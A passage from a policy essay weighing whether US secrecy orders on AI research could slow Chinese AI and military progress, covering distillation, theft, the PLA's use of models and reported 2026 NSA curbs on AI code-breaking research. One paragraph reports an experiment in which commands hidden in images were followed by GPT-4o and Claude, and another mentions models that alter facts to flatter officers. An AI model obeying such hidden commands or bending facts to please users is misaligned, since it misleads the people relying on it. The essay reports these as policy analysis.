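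These figures all compare publicly available models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which the America First Policy Institute estimates are about two months ahead of their public ones, so the true lead may be longer. Four to eight months is a fair range for the public gap in 2026. This range measures how quickly Chinese companies catch up by all routes combined and doesn't show which routes matter.

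### Papers and open-weight models

AI know-how reaches rival developers fastest through published papers. In 2017 researchers at Google published the *transformer*, the arrangement of layers that nearly all large language models in China and the United States still use. They presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so an official who wanted to keep it secret would have had to foresee that it would matter for almost everything else in AI. Secrecy would also have kept it from OpenAI, which built its GPT models on it.

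Leading American companies now publish much less because they do not want to help competitors. A secrecy order would therefore change little at those companies and much more at universities, which still publish routinely.

Open-weight models spread AI capabilities and some know-how. Anyone who downloads one can see how its layers fit together, though the weights do not show what the developer trained it on or which approaches failed. An American secrecy order could not stop this spread, because Chinese companies now release many of the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, and that other developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

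A secrecy order might deny a rival little, as one American release shows. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights had been public since January. Eleven days before OpenAI's release, Alibaba had published a model that scored 145.3. OpenAI's model was smaller and so cheaper to run. Chinese engineers may have learned something from its design, but they already had free access to more capable models.

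### Researchers who change employers

When researchers change jobs, they take with them their tacit knowledge and their memory of which experiments failed. In early 2025, for example, Wu Yonghui, a long-serving AI researcher at Google, moved to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lead research on its models. A researcher's general skills can help a new employer even if nobody breaks a promise or copies a file.

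The only broad figure on the movement of AI talent covers migration to the United States, which has dropped by 89% according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Fewer arrivals mean fewer people who could later take American know-how home, but also more of the best researchers already working elsewhere. The figure does not measure how many researchers leave American laboratories for Chinese ones, or what they know.

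A secrecy order could deter departing researchers from describing a particular method, since they could face prison as well as a lawsuit, but it could not easily stop them from recognising when an approach proposed by a new colleague will not work.

### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI technology involved a single employee. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he copied confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account over about a year. During that time, he was involved with Chinese technology companies, including one he founded.

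The stolen files described the chips and software that Google uses to run its AI data centres. They could have helped a Chinese company build better infrastructure, but they did not contain a finished frontier model. Ding's conduct was already a crime under trade secret law, so a secrecy order would have added little beyond another charge.

Security at AI companies seems to have been poor enough for other thefts to go unnoticed. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some top laboratories had rejected their own researchers' calls for better security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the risk but feared falling behind if it spent time on security. The Harrises found that most laboratories had improved somewhat by 2025, but not enough to keep out Chinese intelligence.

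No public evidence shows that a particular Chinese model owes its performance to stolen weights. This is only weak evidence against theft, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company could train stolen weights further until they no longer resembled the original. But East Germany's experience suggests that theft alone probably could not keep Chinese developers within months of the frontier, since they would have to steal repeatedly and still build the data centres.

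### Learning from the answers

When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reprinted by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation had since moved from universities into ordinary industrial use.

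The alleged scale of distillation is now much larger. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the American lead, collects Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. By September, according to The News International, Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it suspected were used for distillation. Nobody outside the company has checked these counts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

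Sources disagree on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with the developers' own advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts also give some of the credit to more efficient methods.

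Recent efforts to close this route offer better evidence than the accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking distillation. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers estimated that losing access to distillation completely would increase their lag by three to six months, to nine months. But these are one anonymous account and one leaked forecast, and large AI projects often run late for other reasons.

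The companies achieved this delay by controlling who could use their products and how. A secrecy order on research would not have produced it, because their training methods were already secret.

### Independent reinvention

A rival may also make the same discovery independently. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (2019), Léveillé, then at the RAND Corporation, argued that most AI secrets cannot last because the best teams usually perform almost equally well. In a 2017 contest to recognise objects in photographs, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In another contest, to fool image-recognition programs, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. He inferred that a separate, secretive team was unlikely to do much better than the rest.

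Close scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If a test is too easy, good and excellent methods both score near the maximum. Those contests also required far less computing power than a frontier model does now, so many more teams could compete.

Léveillé's other example concerned GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. By August, two recent master's graduates had built a similar model and posted it online. OpenAI had not released the full model's weights, the training code or the training data, but it had published a paper on the design and released a much smaller version. Because the graduates could work from a public design, their speed does not show how soon others could work out a method that a developer keeps secret.

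### The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's o1 is a better test, because the company withheld the method. It released an early version in September 2024. o1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the working, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it disclosed that it had used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each question.

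A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained them. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times, and the training program adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. As training continued, the model began to write out longer reasoning and revisit its mistakes.

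There is good evidence that DeepSeek could have found this method itself. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the form of reinforcement learning that it later used for R1. Moonshot described a similar approach in the same week as the R1 paper, so at least two Chinese companies had arrived at it. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in small models by following DeepSeek's paper. The method therefore works without help from o1, although this does not show how DeepSeek found it.

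DeepSeek also had hints from OpenAI. Before o1, a company that spent heavily on this kind of training risked getting nothing for its money. OpenAI's announcement showed that the investment could pay off and roughly what approach to try, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet scientists that a bomb was possible. OpenAI could hardly have kept this secret while selling the model.

There is evidence of copying, but it is incomplete. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, these campaigns had begun by late 2024 and included attempts to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. That timing is consistent with R1 having been trained on copied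 reasoning, and the Shanghai project proves that Chinese researchers were training on o1's answers by November 2024. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but accepts that its underlying model was trained on web pages containing AI-written text.

The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek did most of the work itself, after OpenAI's success showed which approach worked. Distillation may have improved the result, but the earlier paper and Moonshot's parallel work suggest that DeepSeek did not depend on it. Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a lead of perhaps four months, until DeepSeek published the method in its paper.

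DeepSeek caught up with American companies on one method but did not stay level with them. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's data that the best Chinese models were about 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 appeared, and 9 points behind by November 2025. American companies had moved on to further improvements and had more chips to apply them.

### How the delays combine

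A rival with several routes to the know-how can get it quickly even if each route is slow, because only one has to succeed. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose the Ohio company keeps its training method secret but sells a model trained with it. On average, a Chinese competitor would take 12 months to reinvent the method, 24 months to steal it, and 8 months to infer it from the product. Suppose also that the three routes are independent and that each route's chance of success in a given month doesn't depend on how long the competitor has been trying.

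A route that takes 12 months on average succeeds at a rate of 1/12 a month. The rates add up:

1/12 + 1/24 + 1/8 = 2/24 + 1/24 + 3/24 = 1/4 a month

The expected delay is one divided by the combined rate, or four months, which is half the expected delay for the fastest route alone. The chance that the method is still secret after *t* months is e^(−*t*/4), or 37% after four months and 5% after a year.

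| Route closed | Combined monthly rate | Expected delay | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 4 months | – |
| Theft | 5/24 | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Reinvention | 1/6 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Inference from the product | 1/8 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Theft and inference | 1/12 | 12 months | 8 months |

Perfect security against theft adds only about 24 days to the competitor's delay, because the competitor would usually have succeeded by another route first. If inference were already impossible, the same security would add four months, raising the delay from 8 months to 12. Measures that close different routes therefore add more delay together than the sum of what each adds alone.

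A secrecy order delays a competitor by the full four months if the company would otherwise have published the method, since the competitor would have had it at once. If the company would have kept the method as a trade secret anyway, the order helps only as far as it discourages theft and careless disclosure.

The real delay could easily be shorter. Three Chinese companies might each be trying to reinvent the method, each taking 12 months on average, and the first to succeed might publish it, as most Chinese laboratories do. Reinvention alone would then have a rate of 1/4 a month, and with the other two routes the expected delay would fall to 2.4 months. Progress on one route can also speed up another. An engineer who learns from the product roughly what the method does can reinvent it faster, and a spy who knows its name can search for the right file. On the other hand, a method that depends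 on many small tricks may take some minimum time to reproduce, and a constant rate doesn't account for that.

### The case that secrecy still helps

Some know-how may stay inside companies for much longer than the reasoning method did. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text (*pre-training*), then teach it to give useful answers (*post-training*). Mowshowitz judges Kimi K3 to be closer to the American frontier in post-training than in pre-training. We would expect this if rivals learn mostly from models' answers, which reveal more about post-training. But pre-training also needs the most chips, so the same pattern could arise if Chinese companies knew exactly what to do but lacked the chips to do it.

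Kimi K3's poor hacking results also fit the view that some abilities do not spread easily. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only what they contain, and American companies restrict answers about hacking. Even the Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

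Lack of computing power limits what rivals can do with the know-how they get, and a secret training method may be of little use to a company that cannot run it. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models, and The Business Times reports that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

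Yet skill has often made up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Four months later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored only about two points lower and took less than a hundredth as much computation to train. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot had the advantage of coming later, but the difference in computation would still be large even if the estimate were far off.

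A short delay may also set a rival back further than it used to. The American frontier on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 154 in November 2025, or slightly less than one point a month. Epoch found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in 2026. If that gap corresponds to four to six months, each month of delay now puts a rival 1.3 to 2 points behind. The comparison is rough, because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds tests, but it supports Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now".

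If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the company with the best model could improve its next one faster than its competitors, and a lead of a few months might widen by itself. Insiders told the Harrises that AI had written up to half of their laboratories' code by February 2025, and that they expected 75% by the end of the year. A widening lead is plausible, but the gap has so far tended to shrink while AI has taken on more of the work. Chinese developers can also use AI for their own research, including the American models they can still access.

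tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that today's gap does not show what would happen if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. If most of their progress were homegrown, they would soon overtake an American industry that paused. If most of it came from the United States, they would slow down too. The same distinction matters for secrecy orders, because an order can reduce only the American contribution. Nobody has measured how large that is.

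### What an order could still protect

The best candidates for a secrecy order are methods that leave few traces in a product and that few other people are close to finding. They include ways of choosing pre-training data, keeping a very large training run stable, and getting thousands of chips to work together. An order would help most where researchers would otherwise publish these methods or discuss them openly.

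Methods that a company uses only on its unreleased models are also easier to protect, since rivals can't learn from the models' answers. In the invented example, this raises the expected delay from 4 months to 8. The protection weakens once the company starts to sell the model, so a secrecy order on a commercial product's training method works only for a limited time unless the government also restricts sales.

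Methods that save computing power are the hardest to judge. A shortage of chips makes them valuable to a rival, but it also gives the rival's researchers the strongest reason to find them on their own. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, an American secrecy order on a similar design would keep little from Z.AI.

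Léveillé thought the Pentagon should worry less about a technology's technical details than about its intended uses. A Chinese laboratory might reinvent the Ohio company's method or infer it from the product, but it would need a spy or a leak to learn that the US Air Force planned to put the software on a reconnaissance aircraft. However, American officials can already classify such plans without restricting the company's research.

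## What rival armed forces need in order to use AI

Even if a Chinese company obtains American AI know-how within months, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) may have little use for it. The fourth of the five claims is that a rival's armed forces need the information a secrecy order would withhold. The best public evidence on this concerns the PLA, which advertises for much of its software and lets its researchers publish papers and patents.

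### What the PLA tries to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the largest study of AI-related tenders from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It draws on more than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read many of them themselves. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines in sonar recordings, spot camouflaged soldiers, produce deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests seemed designed to counter American strengths at sea and in space.

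Tenders show only what a buyer wanted, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the products worked or entered service. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments. The sample excludes anything classified. Other researchers would struggle to check the study because the tenders have gone offline and it does not cite them individually.

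More recent tenders name particular Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports dozens of procurement documents in six months for tools based on DeepSeek. The foundation's analyst reviewed several hundred tenders, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of Jamestown's examples. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so dozens in six months is a tiny share.

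In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published further examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a training range where personnel practise hacking. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model. Their Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they had good reason to mention such an operation, although the report's classified annex might describe one.

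The tenders suggest one way secrecy about general AI methods could hurt the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, point out that private companies, not the Chinese government, develop China's best models. They infer that slowing those companies would also slow the PLA. They were arguing for controls on chips, but the same reasoning applies to know-how. The argument holds only if the PLA needs the newest models, though, and the military research China has published relies mostly on old ones.

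### Llama and other American models

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described building it on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They took a fairly small version, with 13 billion weights, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

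When Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta replied that its licence forbade military use. But Meta had no practical way to enforce the licence against people who already had the weights. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

ChatBIT was probably not unique. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged it very likely that the PLA had used models from Meta, OpenAI and others for intelligence work. Reuters later reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them supplied by the Jamestown Foundation, and found that military researchers widely used distillation. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), one PLA unit did not trust outside models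 with classified information, so it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same job inside military networks.

Reuters describes this as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the force that operates China's missiles. Outsiders evidently struggle to tell even who is using these models, let alone how well they work.

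Some of the papers do not show dependence on the United States. Engineers also use distillation to shrink their own models, as researchers at a PLA university did so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operators.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the Llama model behind ChatBIT was also well behind the best models when the paper appeared. Chinese military researchers seem to have found such models good enough for summarising code or answering questions about documents. But Cheung notes that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the papers show only the minimum that the PLA can do now.

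CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that Americans should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are (CNAS 2026). It finds that these systems can already contribute meaningfully to hacking operations. If that is right, a rival kept six months behind may still have a useful weapon.

### What else a military system needs

An armed force needs much more than a model to use AI. Suppose the PLA wants to use AI to detect American submarines, as many of its tenders suggest. The table lists each thing it would need and whether an American secrecy order on AI research could stop the PLA from getting it.

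| Ingredient | Could an order on AI research withhold it? |
|---|---|
| General AI model | Only improvements that Chinese companies cannot find or copy |
| Military data | Not China's own recordings, but possibly American ones |
| Computing power | No, though export controls can |
| Sensors and weapons | No, though other secrecy rules protect American designs |
| Testing | Partly, by hiding which methods have failed |
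| Trained staff | No |
| Doctrine (an army's agreed way of fighting) | Very little |

Data may be the hardest of these to replace. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the data AI learns from sets it apart from other software, and that a narrow model built for one military task can do that task better than a general one. They cite Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which are not general-purpose models and used personal data to help select targets in Gaza. Another army that obtained the algorithms would still need its own data on the people it wanted to find.

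China needs recordings of American submarines to train AI to recognise them. The US Navy owns the best recordings and can classify them without any new power over AI researchers. Léveillé wanted the Pentagon to publish some of its data sets so that civilian researchers would work on military problems, and he suggested holding back part of the data or releasing altered versions. Such precautions would be essential for recordings of American equipment, which a rival could not get from civilian sources.

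The PLA also seems short of chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China without a licence, to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware, though they cannot tell how much of it the PLA obtained. Many other tenders require Chinese hardware. The PLA can download the models free but has to search for chips to run them, so it probably needs the chips more.

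Testing takes time because a model that works in a laboratory may fail in the field. Léveillé points out that a program for recognising targets can become much less accurate when it gets the wrong kind of image or runs on the wrong hardware. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese military researchers complaining of small test samples, unpredictable delays and, in one model, over-aggressive choices of target. The researchers were also reported as calling DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and its V3 more compact. Either they or the report made a mistake, because the two models have the same number of weights.

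How much a secrecy order can achieve depends on the requirement that takes a rival longest to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PLA needs six months to get a better model, 18 months to collect submarine recordings, and another 12 months to test the system once it has both. The system would be ready in 30 months. An order that delayed the model by four months would not change that date, because the engineers would still be waiting for recordings. The order would have to delay the model by more than a year to postpone the system.

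A model that can find and exploit software flaws is close to being a weapon in itself, because hacking doesn't require hardware such as sonar or missiles. If American secrecy delayed that ability in Chinese models, most of that delay would carry over to the PLA. The fourth claim is therefore much stronger for research on automated hacking than for research that might help detect submarines.

### Why armies are slow to copy

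Political scientists who study how military innovations spread have long doubted that access to information is the main obstacle. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a country adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation. Any navy could read about the carrier battles of the Second World War, but very few built a large carrier fleet. In a 2018 essay on AI, Horowitz expected advances from civilian industry to spread faster than advances with only military uses.

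Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), put more weight on the difficulty of the technology. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship. China had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even though its hackers had stolen data about them. Modern weapons are so complex that much of the knowledge of how to build them is tacit and exists only in the firms that have built them. China has since put its own engines in its stealth fighters, so lacking this knowledge only delayed it.

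A model's weights are much easier to copy than a jet engine, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The Gillis' argument applies mainly to the rest of a military system, such as linking the model to radars and missiles and making it reliable. A secrecy order on general AI research would therefore cover the part that a rival can copy most easily, but not the parts that the rival would struggle with.

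American experience suggests that organisation matters for AI too. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and the interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. These are opinions rather than measurements, but OpenAI sells AI models and had no obvious reason to play down the models' importance.

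The PLA is trying to fix organisational problems of its own. China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop AI, according to Probasco and colleagues, so the PLA publishes tenders partly to attract commercial firms. Even so, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that 11 of the top 15 AI contract winners on its list were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that the Jamestown Foundation examined.

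AI could also make up for poor organisation, which would weaken Horowitz's theory. The PLA distrusts the judgement of its own officers, and Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason it wants AI to advise them. If a better model could replace skill that the officers lack, American know-how would be worth more to China than the theory implies. But this may not work well, because an officer with poor judgement is unlikely to notice when a model alters facts to suit his biases. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the PLA's own newspaper warned of models that do this.

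### Hiding the use instead of the method

If armies are slow to turn methods into weapons, a government may gain more by hiding what it intends to do with a method than by hiding the method itself. Léveillé recommends hiding the intended use because disclosing it could reveal a military objective that the rival had not expected.

Suppose the US Air Force uses the Ohio company's software to find a rival's mobile missile launchers in radar images. If the rival discovers this, it can put four decoys beside each launcher. If the software cannot tell the decoys from the launchers, only one in five of the targets it finds will be real, and ten missiles will hit two launchers on average instead of ten. The rival can do this without knowing anything about how the company trained the software.

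The example holds only if the use would surprise the rival. Any government with missile launchers already assumes its enemies are looking for them. The secret worth keeping would be more specific, for example that the software can now detect launchers under a particular kind of camouflage net.

A government can reveal a lot to its rivals by publishing how it intends to use AI. Probasco and colleagues learned from the PLA's tenders how strongly it wants to find submarines and track satellites, and they advised the United States to invest in deception and in ways of defeating Chinese sensors. The PLA probably accepted this risk because it wanted bids from companies it had not worked with. The Pentagon faces a similar choice if it wants help from AI companies that lack security clearances.

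### Findings that lose their value once known

Léveillé's distinction between know-how and intent does not hold when a method has only one use. A technique for blinding a particular radar, for example, reveals both. Such findings are the best candidates for secrecy, because the enemy can start work on a remedy as soon as it learns of them.

In the Second World War, for example, British and German scientists each discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Each side kept quiet for fear that the other would copy it, and Britain waited until July 1943 to use the strips, in a raid on Hamburg. It lost only 12 of 791 bombers that night, far fewer than usual. The Germans began to adapt within weeks. Although Germany already had the idea, British secrecy had kept it from learning that Britain was ready to use the strips.

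Cheung describes an experiment in which researchers at a Chinese university with military links hid written commands inside images of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude reportedly followed the commands. An army that could use this method against an enemy's image analysis would want to keep it secret until a war, since the enemy could otherwise train its models to ignore such text. The Chinese researchers published it instead, which gave American developers a chance to fix the problem.

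A bigger finding could affect the balance between nuclear powers. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of normal progress. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. A navy that discovered a new way to track them would lose much of its advantage if the other side learned what made its submarines detectable and changed how they operated.

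The main objection to secrecy is that a trick that fools Chinese models may well fool American ones, since the two have much the same basic design. A government that hides the trick from its own developers leaves its own forces exposed to it. Léveillé would rather let outside researchers attack the Pentagon's algorithms so that the Pentagon can repair them before an enemy finds the flaws. Sharing the trick with cleared engineers would only partly answer this objection.

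### Models that nobody can recall

A secrecy order cannot take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded. One of the notices in the House committees' report, issued in May, called for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run entirely on an internal military network without internet access. Neither a foreign government nor the company that made a model could switch it off on such a network. Earlier, in October 2024, the PLA had sought models from Zhipu that it could adapt for local use on an office network, according to IANS.

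The PLA can train a downloaded model further on military data, as the makers of ChatBIT did with Llama, and replace it when a Chinese company releases a better one. An American secrecy order could at most delay or weaken the replacement. That might matter a lot if the PLA wanted the model for hacking, because the newest models can do things there that older ones cannot. It would matter much less for translating documents or drafting reports, because the PLA's existing models can already do both.

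## The American curbs on AI code-breaking research in 2026

In autumn 2026, the NSA asked three American AI companies to pause research that might produce methods for breaking codes, according to several news reports. A foreign intelligence service can use such a method almost as soon as it obtains it. The reported request is the closest thing so far to a secrecy order on AI research, but no legal order has become public, and neither the agency nor the companies have directly confirmed the request.

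### What the companies found

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the codes, but said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

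Outsiders suspect that the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves, the two kinds of public-key cryptography that most websites use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using either one was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

An elliptic-curve code starts from a point on a curve and repeats a simple operation a secret number of times. Anyone can see the first and last points, but for the widely used 256-bit curves, the best published method of working out the secret number needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about ten trillion years to finish.

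Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model found a method needing only 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Cryptographers would call the code broken, but the same computer would still need about 40,000 years. If a further improvement cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the computer would finish in two weeks.

Such a discovery could explain an apparent contradiction in the official warnings of December 2. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other government bodies it reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

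### The sequence of events

Much of this account depends on two reports from December 6. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a column in Axios by its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, describes private talks between the companies and the government but names no sources. A Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, relies on two anonymous people familiar with the matter.

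| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks begin about the companies' unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption | VandeHei, no named sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research at the NSA's request | The Jerusalem Post, one anonymous source |
| November | Google's research almost stops, and OpenAI also pauses | Anonymous sources in several reports |
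| December 2 | The NSA and other agencies warn the public to replace older encryption | Official statements |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that they found weaknesses | Published joint statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules for the research | The Jerusalem Post, two anonymous sources |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing technology down | Official statement |

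The reports differ on when the NSA made its request. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the request to some weeks before December 4. Wheatley dates it to the week of the public warning, but also reports that Anthropic had stopped in October. If the October date is right, the NSA must have approached Anthropic by then.

The extent of the pauses is also unclear. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei did not know whether all of them had. Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, on November 30, so any pause there evidently did not stop all publication of its work on codes.

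The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. It says the companies test models' code-breaking abilities, which could mean some of this work continues. When Reuters asked about the pauses, OpenAI referred the agency to the joint statement, and Google and Anthropic did not respond.

On December 8, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The statement and the reports could both be true if the agency believes that a pause in one narrow field does not slow technology as a whole.

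Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to confirming the curbs on the record. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how companies do this research and "who sees what when". His remark implies that officials had already claimed a say in it, though he did not describe a particular request.

### A request without a legal order

There is no public evidence that the government issued a legal order. VandeHei writes that the administration "asked" the companies to pause. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the same action a directive but says the NSA's legal authority is unclear. A classified order is possible, but nobody has reported one.

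SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* calls the legal basis for the Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic's models contested. But the controls came in a letter that Anthropic could publish and a customer could challenge in court, while a private request gives a court much less to examine.

A request also lacks the limited protections of a patent secrecy order, such as the right to petition against it, the right to seek compensation and the requirement that it be renewed each year. The companies that paused their research have no public procedure for obtaining these protections.

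The companies still had reasons to comply. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to a "secret regulatory regime". The Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted that Executive Order 14409 had already given the agency a large part in testing models, including the power to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to all commercial models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A company that needs the agency's goodwill for its next release might find a request hard to refuse, or it might agree that the research was dangerous.

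The rules reported on December 6 would go further. Reuters' sources said that the NSA had shared three proposals with the companies:

- **Security clearances.** People in the AI industry would need a government clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- **A first look.** The NSA would see any significant finding from AI code-breaking before others did.
- **Limits on commercial users.** AI companies would make it harder for customers to use their models to find weaknesses in codes.

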